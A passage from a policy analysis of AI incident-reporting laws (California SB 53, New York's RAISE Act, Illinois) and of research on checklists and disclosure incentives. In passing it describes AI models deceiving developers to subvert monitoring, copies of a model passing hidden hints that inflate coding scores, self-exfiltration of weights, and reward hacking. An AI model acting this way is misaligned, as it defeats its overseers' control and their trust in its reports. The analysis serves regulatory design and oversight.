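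SB 53 also covers models that the public never sees. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. The EU's Model Report has no equivalent for models that are never put on the market. But because California's summaries cover assessments rather than events, an unusual incident would appear only if the developer had connected it with a catastrophic risk and decided to include it. The law also doesn't define "internal use", so it is unclear whether a training run counts.

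### California's critical safety incidents

All frontier developers, large or not, must report critical safety incidents. SB 53 recognises four kinds:

1. Someone or something accesses, modifies or takes a model's weights without authorisation, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
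4. A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to elicit the behaviour.

Under California's law, developers must report stolen weights and loss of control only if someone is hurt or killed. Harm from a catastrophic risk could be damage to property alone, but the damage would probably have to be enormous to meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk. While these three provisions require developers to report harm, the provision on deception applies before any harm has occurred, and it is the state's only duty to report signs of risk from individual events.

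Each phrase in that provision excludes some failures. It doesn't cover a model that breaks its rules openly, or one that deceives a customer rather than its developer. A company also doesn't have to report deception that occurs in a test designed to provoke it, though the same behaviour in a test of something else would count. This exclusion is sensible, since developers might otherwise run fewer such tests. The last condition is probably the hardest to meet, because someone at the company has to conclude that a single episode demonstrates a materially higher risk of mass casualties or a billion dollars of damage.

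The hints in the shared folder would probably not qualify. The copies were allowed to write to the folder, so it isn't clear that they deceived anyone, and inflated scores in one coding run seem far removed from mass casualties. The hints would come closer to qualifying if the copies had disguised them to get past a monitoring program.

If a model copied its own weights to an outside server without injuring anyone, a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report it. In California, the provisions on weights and loss of control wouldn't apply because nobody was hurt, so the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer and the other conditions for deception were met. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the law did not cover an OpenAI hack that year. OpenAI has since called for amendments,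 according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026).

Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The shorter deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

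### California's reporting form

The state takes reports through an online portal linked from the Office of Emergency Services' *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. SB 53 requires the reporting mechanism to include the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies as a critical safety incident, a "short and plain statement" describing it, and whether it was associated with internal use of a model.

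This template requires less than the EU's nine-item template. Companies do not have to report a root cause, a chain of events or their response, although they may include these in their statement and may file an amended report later. The question about internal use is useful because it would let officials count incidents that outsiders could not have seen.

Asking companies to explain why an event qualifies may discourage them from reporting ambiguous events. To file, a company has to argue that what happened meets a legal definition involving death, injury or catastrophic risk. Staff who are unsure may find it easier to decide that the event doesn't qualify. A form that accepted events "of uncertain significance" would require the company to admit less. SB 53 does reduce another deterrent to reporting by exempting incident reports from the state's public records law.

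The public will learn about incidents only in aggregate, through an anonymised summary that the Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature each year. The first is due on January 1, 2027, according to the state's listing for the report.

Each year, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The law doesn't require it to review the definition of "critical safety incident", so if a new kind of failure falls outside the four kinds of incident in that definition, nobody has a specific duty to propose adding it. Singer and colleagues conclude that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information on serious incidents.

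### New York and Illinois

New York enacted its *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025. The state amended the act in March 2026 to align it with California's law, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It repeats California's definition of a critical safety incident, so it will have the same gaps.

New York's deadline is tighter than California's. Developers will have 72 hours from when they determine that an incident has occurred, or learn enough to reasonably believe that one has. California's wording gives a company that is still investigating more room to argue that it hasn't yet "discovered" an incident.

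New York's regulator will also have more power to change what developers report. A new office in the Department of Financial Services can write rules to implement the act, and may consider additional reporting requirements if these would help safety and transparency. It might be able to use this power to ask for reports of near misses without a new law. From 2028, the office must publish an annual report that includes any updates it recommends to the act.

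Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The act covers the same four kinds of incident and sets a 72-hour reporting deadline based on reasonable belief. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and hire an outside auditor begin a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

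The Illinois act's main addition is an annual audit, in which a large developer must pay an independent third party to check its compliance and assess its internal controls. Auditors must check compliance with the section on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries, but incident reporting is in a different section. They would therefore look at whether the company followed its own procedures for identifying incidents, and not necessarily at whether it reported everything it should have. An auditor with access to internal records might still come across an unreported episode.

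Illinois also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel for employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. An employee who uses it gets monthly updates on the company's investigation, and the disclosures go to its officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could help a worried engineer get past an unreceptive manager. The channel covers only dangers that the employee believes to be "specific and substantial", or violations of the act, so a puzzling result is unlikely to qualify.

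In New York and Illinois, a large developer that fails to report an incident faces a fine of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. For a company with revenue above $500 million, the fine may be less of a deterrent than the bad publicity.

The GW Regulatory Studies Center says the three state laws share their scope, definitions and core obligations, apparently by design. Uniform definitions save developers work but do little to get unanticipated failures reported, because an event outside California's definition is also outside New York's and Illinois's. Other states may copy the pattern. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says a consensus is emerging around safety frameworks that developers publish and follow, and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, even though the federal government has opposed state regulation of frontier AI.

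### The OECD's voluntary questionnaire

In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework for the code of conduct that the G7 countries agreed in 2023 under the Hiroshima Process. Organisations that take part answer standard questions about their practices, including how they identify risks, test their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD publishes the answers. This template with open-ended questions lets readers compare companies' procedures, but a company can explain how it would deal with a surprising failure without describing an actual one.

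### The instruments compared

| Instrument | What is listed | What is left open | What triggers a report | Near misses | Training and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code | Four risks; contents of the Model Report; nine items for incidents | Search for other risks; open-ended tests; the argument that risks are acceptable | Release; signs that the safety case no longer holds; a serious incident | Can require a Model Report update, but not an incident report | Incident duty covers the whole life cycle; Model Report arrives only at release |
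| California SB 53 | Ten framework topics; transparency report items; four kinds of incident | Thresholds, tests and safeguards | Release; a schedule for internal-use summaries; a critical safety incident | Only deception of the developer that shows increased catastrophic risk | Incidents count wherever they occur; summaries cover internal use |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | As in California | As in California, but the regulator can add reporting rules | As in California, with a 72-hour limit for incidents | As in California, unless the regulator adds more | As in California |
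| Illinois act (from January 2027; framework and audits from 2028) | As in California, plus contents of the audit report | As in California | As in California, with a 72-hour limit and a yearly audit | As in California | As in California; auditors see internal material |
| OECD framework (voluntary) | A standard set of questions | The answers | A decision to take part | No duty to report them | Questions about practices, not events |

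## How lists and forms change what people notice

The argument for templates assumes that a fixed list of fields doesn't make staff much worse at noticing what isn't on the list. Since the 1960s, researchers in psychology, accounting and medicine have compared people who had a list with people who didn't. In some experiments the list made people overlook things, and in others it led them to report several times as much.

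### Causes left off a diagram

A fault tree is a diagram that starts with a failure and branches into its possible causes. Engineers use fault trees to estimate how often a complex system, such as a nuclear reactor, will fail. In *Facts vs. Fears*, Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1980) describe their 1978 experiment on whether people notice when a fault tree is incomplete.

Researchers gave college students a fault tree for a car that won't start, and asked them to divide 100 such failures among its branches. For 93 students, the tree had six named causes (the battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh branch for "all other problems". Another 29 students saw a tree without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches. In the instructions, the researchers told everyone that the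 named categories probably didn't cover every possibility.

Students with the full tree put 7.8% of failures under "all other problems" and 39% under starting, ignition and mischief combined. So students whose tree lacked those three branches should have put 46.8% under "all other problems". They put 14% there and assigned most of the difference to the causes still listed. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26% to 43%.

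One way to measure the effect is to calculate how much of the missing share people moved to the right place:

share moved = (other on short tree − other on full tree) ÷ share of removed branches

For these students it was (14.0 − 7.8) ÷ 39.0, or about 16%.

| Who took part | Branches removed | Their share on the full tree | "Other" on the full tree | "Other" on the short tree | Share moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
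| Students | Starting, ignition, mischief | 39.0% | 7.8% | 14.0% | 16% |
| Students | Battery, fuel, engine | 53.3% | 7.8% | 22.7% | 28% |
| Car mechanics | Starting, ignition, mischief | 38.1% | 6.0% | 21.5% | 41% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues call them almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, since the mechanics accounted for 41% of what was missing, compared with 16% for students given the same tree. But only 29 mechanics took part, and they still missed more than half. They also knew from experience how cars fail, whereas nobody has comparable experience of alignment failures that haven't happened yet.

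The "all other problems" branch is much like the "anything else" box at the end of many official forms. The students were given that branch and warned that the list was probably incomplete, but they still assigned far too little to it. A template's designer therefore can't assume that a blank box will make up for missing fields.

The experiment measured only what people imagined, though, so a student who gives starter motors too little weight on paper might still recognise a broken one in a car. The results apply more directly to a team deciding in advance which tests to run than to an engineer looking at a strange log.

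### Why the missing causes disappeared

Slovic and colleagues attribute the result to availability, the tendency to judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. They cite earlier research on flood plain residents, who seemed unable to imagine floods larger than those they had experienced.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested availability against two alternative explanations, ambiguity and credibility. Ambiguity means that people may think of a missing cause but file it under a branch that remains. For example, someone might count a bad connection to the starter motor as a battery problem if there is no branch for the starting system. Credibility means that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the causes that matter.

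Each explanation would call for a different remedy in a reporting form. If the problem is availability, staff need to think about failures before they see the form's fields. If it is ambiguity, less is lost, because the failure still reaches the regulator, but under the wrong heading. If it is credibility, the regulator should make clear how little it knows, because developers could reasonably assume that a safety agency would have asked about anything important.

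A second experiment by Slovic and colleagues suggests that ambiguity isn't the only cause. People who saw a shortened tree gave a lower overall probability that a car would fail to start. If they had only moved the missing causes to other branches, that estimate shouldn't have fallen.

The layout of a list can also affect how people weigh its items. *Fault trees*, the original 1978 paper, reports that adding detail to the diagram made little difference, but that people thought a branch was more important when it was split into two. A form with three fields on biological weapons and one on loss of control might therefore make staff take biological weapons more seriously, regardless of the evidence about their own model.

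Experts also leave out branches when they analyse real systems. Slovic and colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems. The systems were supposed to be independent, but their electrical cables ran too close together.

### What prompts bring out

A prompt helps when the problem is on the list. *Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality* compared three questionnaires about the checks that physicians make before prescribing TNF blockers, drugs that suppress part of the immune system. Of the physicians who answered open-ended questions, 50.4% named every check on a short list, compared with 84.0% and 95.0% for the two versions that offered set answers. The share who mentioned a tuberculin skin test was 66% with open-ended questions and 86% and 96% with set answers. Some physicians may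 have recognised the right answer when they saw it, so these figures don't prove that those given prompts examine patients more carefully.

Drug trials offer much more evidence, because researchers have to decide how to ask participants about side effects. They can ask an open question, such as "how have you been feeling?", or go through a checklist of symptoms. Allen, Chandler and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting adverse effects data from participants in clinical trials*, reviewed 33 studies that compared methods of asking. Where they could put results on a common scale, the proportion of people who reported at least one problem was between 0.12 and 0.64 times as high after an open question as with a checklist. So if 80% of patients reported a problem on a checklist, between 10% and 51% would have done so after an open question.

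In 25 of the 33 studies, researchers questioned the same people in more than one way, so earlier answers probably influenced later ones. The others compared separate groups. Bent and colleagues (2006), for instance, randomly assigned patients with enlarged prostates to a checklist or one of two open questions, using a method that Allen and colleagues judged to have a low risk of bias. Again, patients given the checklist reported more side effects, while the two open questions produced similar numbers.

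These studies provide some of the best support for templates. Like the open question, a law that only told developers to report anything worrying might bring in a fraction of the information that a good list would. Templates could also help with unanticipated failures, because a failure that surprised one company could be added to every developer's form within months.

The extra reports from checklists were often, but not always, less important. Of ten studies that questioned the same people in different ways and looked at the nature of the side effects, six found that the open question tended to pick up the more severe or bothersome ones. But in one of the six, by Rabkin and colleagues (1992), the checklist accounted for 61% of the side effects rated severe or very severe. The extra reports also carried some information about the treatments. Three studies found a statistically significant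 difference between treatments with a checklist but not with an open question, although one found the reverse.

Some problems went unreported even with a checklist. Monteiro and colleagues (1987) interviewed patients whose medicine had caused sexual problems, and 36% of them hadn't reported this on an earlier checklist. They were worried about it, and some were secretly taking less of the drug. These patients had noticed the problem but didn't want to report it, and a better list might not have changed that.

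### What checklists miss

A regulator can't tell from a rising total what has happened to reports of problems that aren't on the list. Few of the side-effect studies counted these reports separately, and some discarded them. Allen and colleagues note that Rosenthal and colleagues (1996) kept patients' spontaneous reports only if they matched an item on the checklist. Huskisson and colleagues (1974) decided beforehand that side effects other than hearing and digestive problems were irrelevant. Neither study could have found that a list made people overlook problems that weren't on it.

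De Vries and colleagues (2014) compared a checklist with a less restricted record, a daily diary in which patients with diabetes wrote down any problems. The checklist picked up only about a third of what was in the diaries. But it asked patients to remember the past four weeks or three months, so they could have forgotten problems that they would have written down the same evening.

*How experiences become data* describes two trials of malaria and HIV drugs in which staff asked participants a general question, then went through a checklist, and later interviewed some of them in depth. The checklist revealed problems that the general question had missed, and the interviews revealed some that both had missed. The study concludes that no practical checklist could be long enough to prompt people about everything they had forgotten or thought irrelevant. In these trials, the extra information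 didn't change which side effects staff attributed to the study drugs. But staff were judging cases one at a time, and the paper warns that an effect might become visible only when researchers pool many cases.

These two studies show that lists leave things out, as any list does. To show that a list makes people worse at noticing other problems, researchers have to compare people who had the list with people who had none, as the fault-tree experiment did.

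### When a completed list reassures people

A list might also do harm by making people feel they have finished looking. Asare and Wright (2004), in *The Effectiveness of Alternative Risk Assessment and Program Planning Tools*, gave 69 auditors the case of a company against which the US Securities and Exchange Commission had taken enforcement action for fraud. Auditors who used a standard checklist of fraud risks rated the risk lower than those who had no checklist, even though the company had committed fraud.

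The auditors also had to plan how to investigate, and some received a standard audit programme, a ready-made set of procedures. Those with the programme produced weaker plans for detecting fraud than those without it, measured against a benchmark of what a good plan would contain that a panel of experts had validated. They were also no more willing to consult a fraud specialist.

One explanation is that most items on a fraud checklist look fine even at a fraudulent company, and a page of reassuring answers can outweigh two alarming ones. Another is that completing a standard list feels like a thorough search. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also doesn't show that the auditors missed a warning sign that wasn't on the checklist, because they could have seen every sign and misinterpreted it.

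The reassurance could still affect whether anyone consults a specialist. Asare and Wright found that auditors who rated the risk higher didn't plan better procedures, but were more eager to bring in a specialist. At an AI developer, a low rating on a routine form could mean that an odd result never reaches anyone who understands alignment.

### Engineers reading a datasheet

The experiment closest to an AI developer's situation used a form for describing training data. The field had no standard way to record how datasets were created and what they were suitable for, so *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) proposed that datasets come with a standard document covering both. Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether such a document helps engineers notice ethical problems.

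Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud for about 25 minutes while they planned a project for a fictional chain of jewellery shops. The chain wanted software to detect faces, and later to recognise repeat offenders and "suspicious behavior". The engineers received 171 photographs, in which about 71% of the people appeared to be men and 89% appeared to be white. Boyd also gave a completed datasheet to 11 of the engineers, chosen at random.

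The task contained four deliberate problems: bias in the face recognition, the privacy of the people in the photographs, the privacy of shoppers, and punishing people for crimes they hadn't committed. The datasheet stated that the photographs were mostly of white men and that the people in them hadn't necessarily agreed to their use, but it didn't mention the other two problems.

Seven of the 11 engineers with the datasheet raised an ethical issue without prompting, compared with four of the 12 without it. This is encouraging for templates, but random assignment would produce a gap at least this large in the datasheet's favour about 15% of the time even if the datasheet made no difference. The study also took place in July 2020, during widespread protests about race and policing in the US, when engineers may have been unusually alert to bias.

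Four of the seven raised their first issue while reading the datasheet, which suggests that it prompted them. Its effect on problems it left out is less clear. Across both groups, 15 engineers raised bias from unrepresentative data and nine raised the privacy of people in the photographs, the two problems in the datasheet. Only five raised the privacy of shoppers, and one raised the justice of acting on predicted crimes. Bias in face recognition was already well known, so these totals don't show that the datasheet drew attention away from other problems, and the numbers are too small to compare the groups.

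One engineer found the datasheet's existence slightly reassuring, remarking that perhaps "some of the concerns about the data use have obviously been aired". Such reassurance could lead someone to stop looking for problems too early, but this engineer read the datasheet critically and spent longer than anyone else working through the ethical issues.

After the task, Boyd interviewed the engineers and eventually asked directly whether they had noticed any ethical or legal issues. Seven of them, five without the datasheet and two with it, mentioned an issue only then. By the end, all 12 engineers without the datasheet had raised an issue, as had 10 of the 11 with it, and the one exception hadn't read it. A single open question about the right subject drew issues from people who would otherwise have said nothing, though some may have thought of the issue only when asked.

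These engineers read a finished form, whereas a developer has to fill one in. *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* reports a study in which 14 practitioners at a large technology company answered datasheet questions. All 14 worked from the questions, so the study can't show what they would have noticed without the questions.

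### How the results fit together

The experiments seem to disagree mainly because they measured different effects, all of which can occur when one person fills in one form. A list reminds people of the problems on it, which raises the total number of reports. Problems left off the list come to mind less easily, so people give them too little weight. Completing the list may also reassure people enough that they stop looking for other problems.

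Suppose a training run produces 20 unusual results, and a form has fields for 15 of them. Without the form, an engineer might notice six of those 15 and two of the other five, for a total of eight. With the form, the same engineer might notice 12 of the 15 but only one of the other five, for a total of 13. These numbers are invented, but they show how a form could increase the total noticed by more than half while halving the number noticed outside its fields. Researchers who counted only the total would judge the form a success and miss that decline.

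| Evidence | What the researchers measured | Did they measure unlisted items? |
|---|---|---|
| Car fault trees (Slovic and colleagues) | Share of failures assigned to each cause | Yes, but as estimates and not as things people noticed |
| Physicians' checks (*Effect of response format for clinical vignettes on reporting quality*) | Whether physicians named the recommended checks | No |
| Most side-effect studies (Allen and colleagues) | Total reports, and sometimes their severity | Rarely |
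| Malaria and HIV drug trials (*How experiences become data*) | Extra reports after each stage of questioning | Yes, but with no group that skipped the checklist |
| Fraud case (Asare and Wright) | Risk ratings and the quality of audit plans | Not separately |
| Datasheets (Boyd) | Whether and when engineers raised ethical issues | Yes, but with too few to compare groups |

Only the fault-tree experiment directly compared how people treated the same items on and off a list, and it found a large effect. This is a good reason to suspect that templates make people overlook unlisted problems, especially when a team uses the form to plan its tests. None of these experiments measured how much a form lowers the chance that someone watching a real system will notice an unlisted failure. The effect could be much smaller for an engineer who looks at training runs all day and sees the form only once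 a quarter.

### Asking the open question before the list

If the fields make staff overlook other problems, a form could begin with an open question about what surprised them. Staff would answer it before seeing the fields, then work through the fields and add whatever they were reminded of. This should keep most of the benefit of prompting. Allen and colleagues suggest that open questions and checklists may be complementary and that trials should therefore use both.

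*Evaluating harm associated with anti-malarial drugs*, a survey of researchers, found that 12 of 39 trials used both general and structured questions, 10 used only structured ones, and 7 used only general ones. Doctors face a similar choice when they check which medicines a patient takes, because the medical record already contains a list that may be wrong. UIC Today's *Open-ended questions improve accuracy of patient medication lists* reports research in which starting a patient history with open-ended questions made these lists more accurate.

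This is encouraging, but a patient who mentions an extra medicine is recalling something familiar, while an engineer would have to recognise an oddity that has no name. Trials that ask an open question and then use a checklist show that the checklist adds reports, but not whether people would have mentioned fewer unlisted problems if the checklist had come first. Allen and colleagues found two studies that randomised the order of questioning, but one compared two checklists and the other helped validate a new questioning tool.

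The wording of the open question might also matter. Some of the malaria researchers asked whether participants had noticed any change or new complaint, while others asked about serious side effects "from the drug". To answer the second question, a parent has to decide what caused a symptom and whether it was serious, much as developers filling in California's incident form have to judge whether an event qualifies. Asking about anything unexpected would avoid this, but the two side-effect studies that compared open questions found no difference in how many problems people reported.

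Broader fields might also help. Allen and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Greenhill and colleagues in which asking about each body system in turn brought out more additional side effects than asking about those expected from the particular drug. A form for AI developers might similarly include questions about each stage of training, or each system the model can write to, alongside questions about known dangers such as cyberattacks. An engineer who had cleared a shared folder of messages between copies of a model would then have a reason to mention it, even if the form had no field for such messages.

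Regulators could test these ideas fairly cheaply by giving engineers the logs of a training run with several planted oddities, only some of which the form covers. One group would answer the open question first, another would complete the fields first, and a third would have only the open question. Counting the unlisted oditties each group reported would measure how the form affects reporting of problems it doesn't cover, which most of the older studies left out.

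## How reporting duties change what firms look for and admit

The experiments on lists and forms mostly tested people who had little to lose by speaking up. Companies often have a lot to lose, and their managers decide in advance how hard to look for problems. An outcome-based duty leaves the search to the company, so it works only if the company chooses to look and then to report what it finds. Economists have modelled both choices, and US pollution and aviation regulators have tried offering leniency in return for honest reporting.

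### Why a firm might prefer not to know

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Customers can't see the danger or whether a firm has tested for it. Mandatory disclosure requires a firm to publish whatever it learns, while voluntary disclosure lets the firm withhold it.

In one example, nine out of ten customers value a product at 5 units of money and the tenth values it at 7. The product costs nothing to make. It does each user either 4 units of harm (a 25% chance) or 6 units (a 75% chance), so the expected harm from an untested product is 5.5. Firms don't have to compensate anyone for the harm. Finding out the true harm costs half of the firms 0.2 per potential customer and the other half 1.

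If disclosure is mandatory, a firm's profit per potential customer depends on what it does:

- If it doesn't test, only the customers who value the product at 7 will buy. They will pay 7 − 5.5 = 1.5, and they are a tenth of the market, so the profit is 0.15.
- If it tests and finds harm of 4, it can charge 1 and sell to everyone, for a profit of 1.
- If it tests and finds harm of 6, it can charge 1 but sell to only a tenth of the market, for a profit of 0.1.

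The expected profit with a test is 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.325. Testing therefore adds 0.175, which is less than the 0.2 it costs, so under a duty to publish everything, no firm tests and there are no results to publish.

If disclosure is voluntary, a firm with a bad result can stay silent and look like a firm that never tested. Customers know that some firms do this, so they assume a silent firm's product does 5.71 units of harm on average. A silent firm then earns only 0.129. A firm that tests can expect to earn 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.129 = 0.346 before the cost of testing, which is 0.218 more than it would earn without testing. Firms that can test at a cost of 0.2 therefore now do so.

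The last row of the table applies the same numbers to a rule that Polinsky and Shavell mention but don't work through. Under this rule, firms that can test cheaply must do so and publish the results. Welfare is the value customers get from the product, minus the harm and the cost of testing.

| Rule | Firms that test | Firms that publish good news | Firms that publish bad news | Average welfare |
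|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory disclosure | None | None | None | 0.150 |
| Voluntary disclosure | Half | 1 in 8 | None, though 3 in 8 have some | 0.163 |
| Mandatory disclosure and a duty to test | Half | 1 in 8 | 3 in 8 | 0.163 |

In this example, voluntary disclosure works better than mandatory disclosure because it brings out more good news. But it does little to help a regulator who wants to hear about failures, because firms that find them say nothing. Firms publish bad news only under the duty to test. That news adds nothing to welfare here because it changes nobody's purchase, but a regulator might use it to prevent an accident.

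### What a duty to test can cover

A duty to test can also be wasteful. If the regulator required every firm in the example to test, including those that would have to pay 1, average welfare would fall to −0.225. Polinsky and Shavell agree that mandatory disclosure would be best if governments could perfectly regulate testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so.

Their examples of existing duties show how narrow rules can be when each one tests for a single hazard that someone thought of. US bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but they don't have to test them with a heavier rider or check whether the brake cables last. Mattress makers must expose a mattress to a flame and observe it for 30 minutes, but they don't have to test whether the smoke is toxic.

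Like a template, a duty to run named tests therefore doesn't cover failures that nobody has imagined. The law would have to require a general search to find them, as the EU's code of practice does with open-ended tests.

US drug regulation combines required testing with an open-ended reporting duty. During trials, companies must report side effects that are both serious and unexpected, as well as animal results that suggest "a significant risk for human subjects". They can't easily avoid such findings, because they must run the trials to get a drug approved for sale.

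### Developers who would look anyway

AI developers are in a similar position, since they can't build a model without testing it. Polinsky and Shavell's second example fits this case better. It has the same customers and costs as the first, but the chance of the lower level of harm is 80% instead of 25%. Testing is now worth 0.22 to a firm even under mandatory disclosure, so firms that can test for 0.2 test under either rule. Average welfare is higher under mandatory disclosure, at 0.79 against 0.70, because under voluntary disclosure some customers buy products that do them more harm than the products are worth to them.

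Developers also discover failures without running special tests. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. During limited use inside the company, staff saw new kinds of failure that the existing pre-release evaluations hadn't caught. OpenAI paused access and built new evaluations from what it had learned. Staff would probably have seen those failures even under a reporting duty, because they were using the model for their own work.

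But while noticing a failure may take no effort, following it up does. The engineer who found messages in a shared folder could clear the folder in ten minutes, or spend a month working out whether earlier models had done the same thing. The longer investigation might turn a curiosity into a reportable event, which gives a nervous manager a reason to stop at ten minutes. Managers have the same reason to avoid monitoring tools that would find misbehaviour without improving the product.

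The model also assumes that a firm can't make its product safer after a bad result. An AI developer that finds reward hacking can retrain its AI and sell something better, so it has more reason to look. Polinsky and Shavell do consider customers who can protect themselves once they know about a risk, for example by taking a drug only with meals. Customers' ability to do this gives firms an extra reason to test and disclose, but firms would still hide sufficiently bad results.

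In the model, disclosure hurts firms because customers read the bad news and stay away. A confidential report to a regulator wouldn't have that effect, so California's decision to exempt incident reports from its public records law should make developers less afraid of finding problems. A regulator could still scare them by delaying a release whenever it received a report.

Polinsky and Shavell also assume that the state can at least sometimes find out what a firm knows by issuing subpoenas or taking testimony under oath. This is plausible for a completed test report, but much less so for one engineer's hunch about some odd text files.

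Liability also affects whether mandatory disclosure matters. If firms had to pay for all harm, whether or not they were careless, customers would expect full compensation and wouldn't need to know the risk, so it wouldn't matter whether disclosure was mandatory. That result is hard to apply to the catastrophes that AI laws mention, because the damage could exceed what a developer could pay.

### When reporting costs less than hiding

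Once a firm knows about a problem, it has to decide whether to admit it. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, study people who have done something harmful and can confess or keep quiet. Someone who cares only about the expected cost will confess if

r ≤ p × s

where *r* is the penalty for those who confess, *p* is the chance that the authorities will catch someone who doesn't, and *s* is the penalty for those they catch. If a company has a 10% chance of being caught and would then pay $10 million, it should confess as long as the penalty for confessing is no more than $1 million.

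Inspectors can also examine a violation without recognising it. Kaplow and Shavell allow for this by multiplying the right-hand side by the chance that an inspector who looks will recognise what happened. That chance could be very low for unanticipated failures. If a regulator has a 20% chance of examining the relevant training run, and then a 25% chance of understanding what it sees, the chance of catching the developer is only 5%.

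New York's fine for a first failure to report an incident is at most $1 million, so at 5% the expected fine is $50,000. The developer may face no fine at all for reporting, but a report can still cost it money through a delayed release, lawyers' fees and bad press. If it expects those costs to come to $5 million, a fine of $1 million won't persuade it. The regulator would need a penalty of $100 million, or a much better chance of finding out. (Companies also care about their reputations, and many employees want to do the right thing, so the real sums will be less bleak than this.)

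The condition also shows how large the discount for confessing should be. Setting *r* equal to *p* × *s* means reducing the penalty by *s* × (1 − *p*), so the discount should be greatest when the authorities are least likely to find out on their own. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a criminal who confesses when the police have little evidence, who should get a larger reduction than one who confesses after they have built a case. Likewise, a developer that reports a strange result nobody outside the company has heard of should get a much larger discount than one that reports after a journalist has called. Kaplow and Shavell think that in practice discounts are often too small to make confessing worthwhile.

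Reducing the penalty for self-reporting won't help if a firm doesn't know it has anything to report. Kaplow and Shavell give the example of a company that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is a regulated toxic substance. An AI developer whose staff mistake a reportable failure for a storage bug is in the same position, whatever the penalties are.

Combining the two models shows that heavy penalties for concealment also make ignorance more attractive, because they fall only on firms that knew something. Suppose a developer could search its training logs for $1 million, with a 20% chance of finding a failure. If fixing that failure would be worth $7 million, the search has an expected benefit of $1.4 million. The table shows what a developer that cared only about money would do, assuming that any penalty for hiding is large enough to make it report what it finds. All the numbers are invented.

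| Rule | Expected gain from searching | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| No duty to report | 1.4 − 1 = +$0.4 million | Searches and keeps quiet |
| Heavy penalty for hiding; a report costs $5 million | 1.4 − 1 − (0.2 × 5) = −$0.6 million | Doesn't search |
| Heavy penalty for hiding; a report costs $1 million | 1.4 − 1 − (0.2 × 1) = +$0.2 million | Searches and reports |

A heavy penalty for hiding safety problems makes a developer report those it has already found, but it can also discourage the developer from looking for more if reporting is burdensome. Keeping the burden low removes this side effect. If that isn't possible, the regulator has to require developers to look for problems as well as report them.

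### What companies confess to when they get leniency

A safe harbour is a rule that protects people from some or all penalties if they meet set conditions. In 1995 the US Environmental Protection Agency introduced one, the Audit Policy, which waives or reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own environmental violations.

Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that companies improved their compliance and environmental performance after they disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves. Regulators treated disclosure as a sign of good management and moved their enforcement effort elsewhere. The companies' improvement suggests that this shift was justified.

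An earlier version of the study found that accidents and other abnormal events that released toxic pollution became less common at facilities that had committed to self-policing. But Toffel and Short found strong evidence of this only at facilities with clean records, and none at those with a history of problems. A well-run plant may be more likely both to disclose a small violation and to fix it, so disclosure could be more a result of good management than a cause of it.

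It is less clear what gets companies to disclose in the first place. In a 2007 draft, Toffel and Short reviewed studies in which firms confessed when they feared being caught, as Kaplow and Shavell's condition predicts. But *Corporate self-policing and the environment* found no evidence that inspections and enforcement made companies more likely to use the Audit Policy. It compared all 551 companies that used the policy between October 1998 and September 2000 with 551 randomly chosen companies that hadn't used it but had been caught breaking an environmental law.

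Comparing companies that confessed to violations with companies that got caught may understate the effect of inspections on confession. Officials often discover violations by inspecting, so the companies that got caught would tend to include many that had been inspected. The comparison also omits companies that broke the law but neither confessed nor got caught, which are the ones a regulator would most like to understand.

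The same study found that companies tended to use the policy to disclose violations of reporting rules rather than more serious emissions or permit violations. Large companies used it more than small ones. A count of disclosures could therefore make a safe harbour look very successful while the worst problems stayed hidden. An AI regulator that offered leniency might similarly receive many admissions of late filing but few reports of models evading control.

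These companies also had rules to check themselves against. The Audit Policy is therefore evidence about whether firms will admit violations they can recognise, but it provides little evidence about whether they would recognise a failure that no rule describes.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

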